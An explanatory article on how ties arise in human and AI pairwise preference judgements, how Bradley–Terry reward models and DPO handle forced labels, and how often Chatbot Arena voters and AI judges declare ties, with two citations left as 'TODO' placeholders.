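# Ties in human and AI preference judgements, and what they mean for reward models

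## Pairwise preferences, reward models and the meanings of a tie

Language model developers collect many comparisons between responses. A model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. The rater may be a paid annotator, a chatbot user, or an *AI judge*, which is a language model asked to compare or score responses. Developers use these comparisons to rank existing models and train new ones.

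Raters often cannot name a winner. A *tie* is a recorded judgement that neither response is better, and the *tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which a rater records one. A judgement that names a winner is *decisive*. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, counted them in 29.4% of an early public set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Yet the usual training methods do not account for ties, and raters can record them for several quite different reasons.

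### From two responses to a label

Comparing two responses is easier than scoring them. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 points but still be confident that it is better than another. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also found that comparisons were easier for people to provide than absolute scores in some of their tasks.

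A developer stores each judgement as a triple containing the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The triple does not record how much better the preferred response was or how long the rater hesitated.

From many such triples the developer trains a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each response a single number, its reward. The link between rewards and labels is usually the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

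$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the *reward gap*. If two responses have rewards 3 and 2, the gap is 1 and the first response wins with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Raising both rewards by 100 changes neither the gap nor the probability. Adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves every predicted preference the same, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and two excellent answers can have the same gap as two useless ones.

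When two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a probability of exactly one half of being preferred, because it has no third outcome for a tie. Statisticians have had versions with that third outcome since the 1960s. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that the two-outcome version is still predominant.

Training means adjusting the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each triple the developer computes the loss

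$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and changes the network's weights so that the average loss over the dataset falls.

### What one forced label does to an equal pair

Suppose two responses are equally good, but the form has no tie button, so the rater arbitrarily clicks on the left one. The correct reward gap is zero. The table shows how the loss on this one label changes as the gap grows in favour of the left response. The last column shows how strongly the loss still pushes the gap wider.

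| Reward gap | Predicted chance that the left response wins | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The push weakens but never reaches zero or changes sign, so no finite gap minimises the loss.

More labels on the same pair would help. If $k$ of $n$ raters choose the left response, the best-fitting gap is $\log\frac{k}{n-k}$, which is zero for one vote each way and 0.69 for two votes against one. The gap is infinite only if the vote is unanimous. But two raters who pick at random agree half the time, and five are unanimous one time in sixteen. Many preference datasets have only one rater per pair, so the vote is always unanimous.

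The same problem arises with real preferences. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. With only a few labels, it can easily look as if everyone prefers it. With three labels, all three favour it about half the time. Statisticians call such data separated. When data are separated, as *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) explains, no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists, and the size of any estimate produced depends mainly on the regulariser, a penalty added to keep the numbers small.

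In practice, rewards stay finite because developers use such penalties or stop training early. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights and also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%. So the gap a reward model learns for an equal pair depends more on these training choices than on the two responses.

How much harm this does depends on how undecided raters pick. A reward model can widen the gap between two responses' rewards only by giving weight to some feature in which they differ, such as length. If undecided raters pick at random, their effects on the weight given to length should roughly cancel over many pairs, but if they lean towards the longer response, their choices add up to a preference for length.

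### Training the language model directly

Developers normally train a reward model so that they can use it to tune a language model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they tune the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version from which the tuning began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that skips the separate reward model.

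They start from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. If $\pi$ is the best language model for a reward $r$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The term $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap. What remains is an expression in the language model's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model on the labels directly.

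DPO therefore has the same problem with forced labels, but more severely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 means that the odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one are about 22,000 times higher than under the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that, in the limit, a response that loses every recorded comparison gets a probability of zero, however strong the penalty. They argue that ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward models underfit such data, and that DPO lacks this accidental protection.

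### Four states behind a tie

Letting raters record a tie avoids forced labels, but a reward gap of zero is the right target only if a tie means that the responses are equally good. Suppose a user asks for a lentil soup recipe, and a rater compares two answers and presses "tie".

Perhaps the answers are the same recipe in slightly different words, and the rater values them equally. This is *indifference*. Any small improvement to one answer, such as filling in a missing quantity, would make the rater prefer it.

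A tie can also mean that one recipe is a little better, but the rater would have to cook both to find out. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper built their 1967 model of ties on this idea. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes their assumption that a judge declares a tie whenever the difference they perceive falls below a "threshold of sensory perception", or *tie threshold*. Unlike equality, ties of this kind are not transitive. With a threshold of 1 and recipes worth 0, 0.7 and 1.4, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, yet the third beats the first.

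The rater may also see the differences clearly but be unable to choose because of them, as when one soup takes fifteen minutes but is dull and the other is delicious but takes two hours. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) lists this kind of conflict among the reasons that psychologists and philosophers have found for *indecision*, which here means declining to choose between two options for any reason. If the rater neither prefers one response nor values the two equally, the responses are *incomparable* for that rater.

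Finally, the rater may have no stable preference. A rater who presses "tie" today might have picked the first recipe yesterday, or might pick it now if it appeared on the other side of the screen. McElfresh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that question order and the set of options offered both change the preferences people express.

Under forced choice, asking the same rater twice does not work well for detecting this last state. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person who must choose between incomparable options may pick at random, reverse the choice later, and so look irrational to a system that learns from their choices. Someone who is indifferent, or who cannot see the difference, may reverse their choice too. A tie button makes the repeat more informative, because an indifferent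 rater can press it both times, while a rater with no stable preference will press it only sometimes.

### The small improvement test

Philosophers distinguish indifference from incomparability by making one option slightly better and checking whether the choice becomes easy. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a traveller choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Suppose the traveller knows all this and prefers neither.

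Now the airline takes €20 off the Lisbon flight. The traveller prefers the discounted Lisbon trip to the original one. If the original Lisbon trip and the Barcelona trip were exactly equal in value, the traveller should also prefer the discounted Lisbon trip to Barcelona. If the traveller is still undecided, the two original trips were not equal. With two identical seats on the same flight, by contrast, a discount of one euro on either seat is enough to decide the choice.

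Versions of the Small Improvement Argument existed before Ruth Chang named it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at one for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz's 1986 version concerns a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Most of this literature calls the relation "incommensurability", and some authors keep "incomparability" for the narrower case in which no positive relation can hold between the two options. Chang thinks the options in many hard cases can still be compared. For example, she considers Mozart and Michelangelo "on a par" in creativity, which she takes to be a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal.

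Philosophers disagree about what the test shows. Some say that one trip really is better, or that the two are equal, and the traveller just doesn't know which. Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness in the word "better". *The small improvement argument* (2008), a paper in the journal *Synthese*, argues that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Whichever view is right, for someone training a reward model, a tie is poor evidence that the reward gap was zero if a clear improvement to one response does not break it.

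The tie threshold causes a more mundane difficulty, because a tie can survive a noticeable improvement even when all the values lie on one scale. Suppose the Lisbon trip is worth 5.0 to the traveller and the Barcelona trip 5.9, with a threshold of 1, so that they tie. A discount raises Lisbon to 6.1, which is noticeably better than 5.0 but not noticeably better than 5.9, so the trips still tie. Since the original difference was below one threshold, an improvement of more than two thresholds must break any tie of this kind. If a traveller notices a €20 difference between two Lisbon trips but is still undecided about Barcelona after a €100 discount, the tie is probably not just a failure to notice a small difference in value. This assumes that the threshold is the same for unlike trips as for like ones, which is open to doubt.

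A reward model can represent indifference as a gap of zero between two scores, and an unnoticed difference as a small gap, but it cannot represent incomparability. If it gives Lisbon and Barcelona the same score and the discounted Lisbon trip a higher one, the discounted trip must also score higher than Barcelona. Wang makes the general point that any single reward function presupposes *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

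### When raters disagree

All four states describe a single rater, whereas disagreement occurs between raters. Suppose that fifty raters firmly prefer the quick soup and fifty firmly prefer the slow one. None of them would press a tie button, yet the best-fitting reward gap is $\log\frac{50}{50}$, or zero, the same as if a hundred indifferent raters had chosen at random and split evenly.

Bradley–Terry training cannot distinguish these situations because it fits only how often each response wins. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data it recovers those frequencies if a set of scores can reproduce them, and otherwise finds the closest approximation that scores allow. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over people, so 70% means that seven in ten prefer the first response, but it could equally be read as the chance that one wavering person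 picks it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating the pooled score as a neutral "human preference", since it also depends on who did the rating and on the choice of model and loss.

### Answer formats

Which of these states a dataset can record depends on the options raters are given. Under *forced choice*, the rater must name a winner, so every undecided state is recorded as a preference. A graded scale with an even number of points has the same effect because it has no midpoint. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes one such scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, with eight points running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. A five-point scale usually has a tie in the middle. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, offers a tie button.

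Some interfaces divide the tie into "both good" and "both bad". People hesitate for both reasons. McElfresh and colleagues cite research on consumers who choose nothing when no product appeals to them, and on people who avoid deciding between two very attractive options. But the distinction doesn't affect a Bradley–Terry reward model's predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards, which stays the same when both rise or fall by the same amount.

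In other formats, raters score each response separately, and a tie is a pair with equal scores. *TODO* reports such ties in 17.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large dataset with scores from OpenAI's GPT-4. A coarser scale produces more of these ties, whatever the judge thinks of the responses.

McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and let one group answer that they would flip a coin. People who give this answer are choosing a procedure rather than judging the patients, and may still think one slightly more deserving. A second group had to name a patient. Their votes did not match the first group's, whether the researchers excluded the coin flips or counted each as half a vote for each patient. So one cannot reconstruct forced choices by splitting ties evenly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models a coin-flip option,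 and in another experiment replaced it with descriptions such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", which is closer to "both good".

### How early datasets treated ties

The 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues handled ties with more care than much of what followed. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Besides picking a winner, they could answer that the clips were equally good or that they were unable to compare them. The researchers kept the first kind of answer as a label split evenly between the two clips, for which the loss is

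$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d),$$

where $d$ is the reward gap. This has its minimum at $d = 0$, so an "equally good" label pulls the two rewards together instead of driving them apart. They threw out the "unable to compare" answers. In other words, they treated equality as information about the reward and incomparability as missing data, although nothing guaranteed that a rater who failed to see a difference would press the right one of the two buttons.

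Language-model developers mostly handled ties more simply. Anthropic used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties, and its researchers then reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training. When Meta prepared DPO data for Llama 3 in 2024, it kept the pairs in which raters had marked one response as better or significantly better and discarded those with similar responses. For Qwen2, Alibaba used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, so close pairs were rare. Chen and colleagues, who describe the Llama 3 and Qwen2 cases, consider it wasteful to leave out close pairs, since raters have already spent time on many of them. Rao and Kupper made a similar criticism in 1967 of statistical models that do not allow for "no preference".

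## How often people declare a tie: the Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena's public logs include ties, and they contain more than a million votes in which people had the option to declare one. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models, and can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, "tie", or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

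The last two buttons both record a tie, because neither marks one response as better. Researchers who study Arena often combine these votes and call them draws. A *plain tie* is a vote cast with the "tie" button only.

Voting is optional, and a visitor who can't decide may close the page instead, so the logs probably understate how often people are undecided. The site's design may also discourage ties. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes an interface launched in May 2025 that lets visitors continue with a new pair of models after voting. If the visitor picks a winner, both new models receive the winning answer as context. After a tie, each receives the previous answer from its own side. Someone who wants to build on one answer therefore has a reason to name it the winner, even if the other was just as good.

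### "Tie" and "both are bad"

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted plain ties and "both are bad" separately in 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Plain ties made up 18.7% of the votes and "both are bad" another 17.0%, so voters rejected both answers in nearly half of the draws.

"Both are bad" votes made up an even larger share of ties in the earliest Arena data. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on AI judges, uses 7,738 early votes on 20 models, many of them small open models such as Alpaca-13B. Of these votes, 814 (10.5%) were plain ties and 1,494 (19.3%) were "both are bad". The combined 29.8% is close to the 29.4% that *TODO* reports as tied in early Arena data. If the two sets of votes are alike, about two thirds of the ties in *TODO* were "both are bad" votes.

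Use of the two buttons also changed differently over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 1.26 million votes between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of plain ties stayed flat. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes. The rise also appeared when they compared votes from the same network address on the same pair of models, and they attribute it to voters' rising standards. A draw rate that combines the two buttons would therefore have risen by about 1.6 percentage points a month with no change in the models.

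In their account, a voter rejects both answers when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the qualities the voter perceives and $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept. The difference between the answers does not appear in this condition. Suppose one answer to a maths problem slips in the last line and the other is nonsense from the start. A voter who needs the correct result may press "both are bad" while seeing perfectly well which answer is better. For a reward model, this vote is much weaker evidence of a zero reward gap than a plain tie.

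### Rating models without their draws

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a draw reveals about the two models. It uses three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 text battles between 55 models, 24,000 battles between 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 battles between 17 models that answer questions about images. Roughly 30–40% of the battles in each set were draws. That range fits the combined share for the two buttons, so the paper appears to count both as draws.

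Chess rating systems treat a draw as evidence that the players are equally strong. In the Elo system, a player's rating changes after each game by $K(y - E)$, where $E$ is the score the ratings predicted, $y$ is the actual score and $K$ sets the step size. A draw counts as $y = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.64, so a draw lowers its rating and raises the opponent's by the same amount.

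Tang and colleagues tested whether these adjustments help. They went through the battles in chronological order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected scores were close enough. Then they repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws, though they still predicted the outcomes of those battles. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random.

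| Rating system | Average change, draws skipped | Average change, random updates skipped | Accuracy on search battles, with and without draw updates | Accuracy on image battles, with and without draw updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% | 43.94%, 45.03% | 42.80%, 45.07% |
| Bradley–Terry | +1.1% | −0.1% | 46.28%, 47.29% | 46.96%, 47.46% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | 46.95%, 47.91% | 46.88%, 47.03% |
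| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% | 46.86%, 46.90% | 47.17%, 47.45% |

The average changes are relative, so 3% means about one or two percentage points. Skipping draws helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, and it also improved the prediction of draws. The comparison slightly favoured updating on draws, because Tang and colleagues had tuned the cutoff for predicting a draw with those updates included. They suggest that Elo gained most because, unlike Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, it does not track how uncertain each rating is.

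The gains are consistent but small. Always guessing "draw" would be right 30–40% of the time, and none of the systems gets far past 47% on the search and image battles. The experiment shows that pulling two ratings together after a draw is a mistake on average, but draws may still contain information that a better rule could use.

This result also doesn't show that the two responses were unequal. A strong model and a weak one may both give the capital of France correctly, and a voter who calls this a tie is right about the responses, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the models are equally capable. A reward model scores responses, so this result is no reason to discard ties from its data.

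### Which battles end in a draw

Tang and colleagues suspected that draws depend mainly on the query. They had GPT-4.1 rate the queries from 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale of 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for queries with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely for queries with a subjectivity of 0 (the most objective). If 35% of other battles end in a draw, that means about 48% of battles with the easiest queries do, and about 47% of those with the most objective queries. Most other ratings made no significant difference, but voters were more likely to name a winner on the most subjective queries.

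Tang and colleagues' explanation is that almost any model can answer a very easy query, and that an objective query leads both models to the same answer. Ties of this kind would come from indifference, or from differences too small to notice. Draws were less common on subjective queries, where answers can be good in different ways. If most draws came from incomparability, one would expect them to be more common there.

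This evidence is limited because an AI model supplied the ratings, and the queries it rated as easy may not be the ones voters find easy. The effect also appears only at the bottom of each scale, so it leaves most draws unexplained. The explanation does not fit "both are bad" votes. If these are rarer on easy queries, as seems likely, the effect on plain ties is larger than 1.37.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, provide separate evidence that similar responses produce ties. In the 1.8-million-vote log, 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, as were 43% of votes between different sizes of a model, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Most of the difference remained when they compared pairs whose ratings were equally close. Pairs of models with more similar wording also tied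 more often (correlation about 0.4).

Yet two related models can tie very often and still have a clear winner. When voters did choose between such models, they were more consistent than the ratings implied. The larger Llama 3 model won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, whereas the two models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that voters compare very similar models on the few details that differ.

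### Do closely matched models tie more often?

Tang and colleagues also sorted all 106,000 text battles by the gap between the two models' ratings. Draws were about equally common at every gap size except in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, where they were 4–11% less likely. Tang and colleagues concluded that close ratings have no substantial connection with draws.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that pairs of Arena models tended to have lower tie rates when their decisive votes were more lopsided. For each pair with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee calculated the *preference margin*, which is the distance between a model's share of decisive votes and 50%. A 60–40 split has a margin of 0.10. The correlation between margin and tie rate was −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all the pairs and 21.1% among those with a margin of at most 0.10.

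The two studies use different units of analysis, which can explain at most part of the difference in their results. Lee's correlation is between averages for model pairs, each based on hundreds of votes. Averaging smooths out the differences between queries, so the correlation can be strong even if the margin is a weak predictor of any single vote. But Tang and colleagues also compared average draw rates, over thousands of battles at each distance, so a near-doubling of the tie rate should have been visible.

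The selection of pairs probably matters more. Lee had only 34 pairs, with a median margin of 0.32, so in the median pair the better model won about 82% of decisive votes. In the text battles that Tang and colleagues studied, the rating systems picked the winner of a decisive battle only about 61% of the time. This suggests a typical margin not far above 0.11, so many of those battles were between models that Lee would class as near-ties. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the platform, Arena concentrated votes on models with similar performance because those comparisons were the most uncertain. Lee thinks that pairs with clear differences attracted more votes, which is hard to reconcile with that policy.

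Over a narrow range of margins, the tie rate should hardly change. Bakshi and colleagues fit the Arena votes with a model that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, in which

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two models' ratings on the Bradley–Terry scale, and $\nu$ is the general tendency to tie. If equally rated models tie 35% of the time, the formula gives a tie rate of 34.5% when the better model wins 60% of decisive votes, 33% when it wins 70%, and 29% when it wins 82%. So the nearly flat pattern that Tang and colleagues found is compatible with ties being most common between equally rated models.

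Lee's fall is harder to explain. Starting from 21.1% among near-ties, the same formula predicts about 17% at Lee's median margin, but Lee reports 11.4%. The near-tie figure comes from only six pairs, so chance may explain some of the gap.

The studies may also count different votes. Lee does not specify whether Arena's "both are bad" votes count as ties, but the median of 11.4% is much closer to the 10.5% of plain ties in *DIAL*'s early votes than to the 29.8% for both kinds of vote combined. Combining them would make a fall in plain ties look smaller. If plain ties fell from 21% to 11% while "both are bad" votes stayed at 17%, the combined share would fall from 38% to 28%, a drop of about a quarter instead of a half.

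This still leaves a discrepancy, because draws were at most 11% less likely in the most uneven battles that Tang and colleagues examined. Calculating the plain-tie rate for each head-to-head margin in the full log could settle the matter. The evidence so far supports a weak link between closely matched models and ties, except in Lee's small sample, where the link is strong.

Lee's near-ties also illustrate why the lack of a clear winner between two *models* is not the same as a tie. Detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by $\delta$, with 90% probability at the 5% significance level, takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ decisive votes. That is about 1,050 for a 55–45 split, so if 36% of votes are draws, Arena would need more than 1,600 votes on that pair. With fewer votes, the two models may look equal only because the sample is too small.

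### Human tie rates under other protocols

Outside Arena, human tie rates range from about 1% to about 41%. The lowest rate comes from the 2023 DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, in which people compared summaries of forum posts. *DIAL* also reports human labels for MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, and for PandaLM, a dataset comparing five models.

Two other datasets contain judgements of particular qualities. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) counts ties in 13,952 comparisons of arguments, in which people judged logic, rhetoric and dialectic separately. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) converts ratings of news summaries from the SummEval dataset into pairwise judgements.

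The highest tie rate comes from a small check on answer quality in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026). Eight people each judged 12 pairs of answers to ambiguous factual questions.

| Material | What counts as a tie | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO study | Rater marks a tie | About 1% |
| PandaLM | Rater marks a tie | 10.9% (103 of 945) |
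| SummEval | Rater's average scores are equal | 14.7% (1,175 of 8,000) |
| Arguments | Rater marks a tie on one quality | 14.4% logic, 15.6% dialectic, 17.6% rhetoric |
| MT-Bench | Rater marks a tie | 29.8% (357 of 1,199) |
| Arena, 2023–2024 | "Tie" or "both are bad" | 35.7% |
| Clarified answers | Rater marks "equally good" | 40.6% (39 of 96) |

These numbers do not measure how indecisive each group of raters was, because the material, the question and the available answers all differ. SummEval's raters did not declare ties. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Zhang and colleagues averaged the four scores and recorded a tie when a rater's averages for two summaries were equal. A difference of one point on one quality was enough to produce a winner. Requiring a larger difference would have raised the tie rate even with the same scores.

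Zhang and colleagues interpret equal average scores to mean that the summaries are indistinguishable in quality. But a summary that scores 5, 5, 3 and 3 ties with one that scores 3, 3, 5 and 5, even though the rater scored them two points apart on every quality. If asked directly, that rater might have preferred one summary or found the two incomparable. Ties were about as common among experts (15.9% of judgements) as among crowdworkers (13.9%).

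The argument raters considered one quality at a time, so they did not have to weigh good logic against good rhetoric. This may partly explain why they declared ties less than half as often as Arena voters, although the material they judged was also very different.

The tie rate also depends on which buttons raters have. The MT-Bench labels have no separate category for two bad answers, so a rater who dislikes both has to call a tie or pick the less bad one. The MT-Bench tie rate of 29.8% matches the combined rate of plain ties and "both bad" votes in *DIAL*'s early Arena data, and is almost three times the rate of plain ties alone. This may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if many MT-Bench raters used "tie" for two poor answers.

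Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes different voting options, which include "both good" and "both bad" but no neutral tie. A user who finds two answers equally mediocre has no obvious option. Scale AI's users also see the comparison in the middle of an ordinary chat and can skip it before any answer appears, so people with little interest in comparing answers can drop out before they can declare a tie.

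Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their raters background on the question's intended meaning. The answers came from two assistants designed to handle ambiguous requests. When both assistants had understood the question, a rater could easily find both answers correct and see no important difference between them, much as on Arena's most objective queries. Their 41% is also imprecise. With 96 judgements, a 95% interval runs from about 31% to 50%, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for each person contributing 12 judgements.

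Forced-choice studies cannot be added to the table because, as Zhang and colleagues prove, forced choices alone do not reveal how many raters would have declared a tie. Like the evenly split votes on the two soups, the labels in these studies could come from either firm preferences or random picks.

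## How AI judges compare with people on the same pairs

Human tie rates differ so much between datasets that an AI judge's tie rate is hard to interpret unless people have judged the same pairs. In most studies that collected both human and AI judgements, the AI judge declared far fewer ties than people did. A few studies report high tie rates for AI judges, but in many of those cases the researchers recorded a tie because the judge's verdict changed when they swapped the order of the two responses.

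### GPT-4.1 and Search Arena's voters

In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to judge 5,103 battles from Search Arena, each consisting of one question and answers from two models that can search the web. Human voters called 20.5% of the battles ties and marked both answers as bad in another 11.4%, for a combined tie rate of about 32%. GPT-4.1 recorded a tie in 4.25% of the battles.

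The researchers also tried a method that counts facts. GPT-4.1 lists the facts a good answer should contain, usually 12 or 13, and then checks which of them each answer supports. Each fact is worth about 0.08, and the answer with the higher score wins unless the two scores are within 0.07 of each other, which counts as a tie.

The published counts are enough to reconstruct how both methods treated the 3,475 battles in which the voter named a winner.

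| Verdict | GPT-4.1 as judge | Fact counting |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the voter | 2,298 (66%) | 1,862 (54%) |
| Opposite winner | 1,102 (32%) | 817 (24%) |
| Tie | about 75 (2%) | about 796 (23%) |

A judge can miss a voter's choice by declaring a tie or by picking the other answer (a *reversal*). GPT-4.1 hardly ever declared a tie, so nearly all its misses were reversals. Fact counting missed more of the voters' choices, but about half of its misses were ties.

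GPT-4.1's individual verdicts were almost as reliable as those from fact counting. When the voter and the method both named a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with the voter 68% of the time, and fact counting did so 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 produced more reversals mainly because it named a winner 721 more times. Those extra verdicts added a net 436 matches and 285 reversals, so about 60% of them matched the voter. That is better than guessing, and over thousands of battles it would help to rank two models. In a reward model's training data, however, each of these verdicts would count as much as any other label.

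How often fact counting produces a tie depends on a cutoff the researchers chose. They tried values from 0.05 to 0.15 and kept the one that came closest to an equal split between the two possible winners and a tie in battles that people had tied. Even at that cutoff, fact counting produced a winner in about two thirds of those battles. A wider cutoff would have given more ties and fewer reversals.

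In the 1,628 battles that voters recorded as ties, GPT-4.1 picked a winner about 91% of the time, adding a preference where the voter expressed none rather than reversing one. It rarely declared ties, but did so more often in the battles that people had tied (about 9%) than in the others (2%).

The instructions probably explain part of the gap. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to declare a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, but gave it no rule for two bad answers. Yet even without the "both bad" votes, people declared ties almost five times as often as GPT-4.1.

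### Trained raters with a neutral option

Arena voters are anonymous and may vote carelessly, so their ties might reflect their effort more than the answers. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead used 32 trained raters. They made 4,200 judgements on pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, choosing the more harmless response in half of them and the more helpful one in the other half. They could also answer "neutral", which the interface presented as an equally valid choice.

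The researchers gave four AI judges pairs from the same collection. They first asked each judge whether it preferred either option, and asked for a winner only if it answered yes.

| Rater | Ties on harmlessness | Ties on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 43.9% | 31.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 1.0% | 4.0% |

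The judges almost never declared a tie, even though asking about a preference first should have made ties easier to declare. A difference in wording may have discouraged ties, because the prompt described "no preference" as the two options being equally helpful or equally harmless, which does not fit a trade-off between them. But this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 to 40 percentage points.

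On harmlessness, the judges gave the same answer as the individual rater 45% of the time, about as often as a judge that always answered "neutral" would have. The score is low largely because the judges missed many of the rater's ties. When the rater had a preference, the judges matched it roughly four times in five.

He and colleagues then showed the models one to eight of a rater's earlier judgements and asked them to imitate that person. Where possible, half of the examples were neutral. The models' tie rates rose to between 10% and 20%, still well below the human rates.

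People also differed in how often they chose "neutral". Among the ten who rated both harmlessness and helpfulness, those who chose it often on one tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). This could be because each person has their own tie threshold, or because some people just prefer to answer "neutral". He et al. acknowledge that neutral answers probably come from several decision processes, which their study does not separate.

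These four judges date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 also rarely declared ties on other material. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), it could choose either response or a tie, and it chose a tie for 3.9% of 7,000 pairs.

### Was there a winner to find?

A judge that declares fewer ties than people do may be overlooking real ties or noticing differences that people miss, and human tie rates alone cannot show which. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) avoids this problem by using pairs whose correct verdict follows from how the researchers built them. In some pairs, both answers have the same content and only one has citation-like formatting, so the judge should declare a tie. In others, both answers reach the right conclusion but one supports it more completely, so a tie means the judge has missed a real difference.

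Many real pairs fit neither description, because each response is better in some way. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues give the example of a user who typed only "Potatoes". One model wrote about history and nutrition, and the other wrote about varieties and cooking. The user preferred the cooking answer, but the other answer scored higher on fact counting. A reversal like this can happen without either side misreading the answers.

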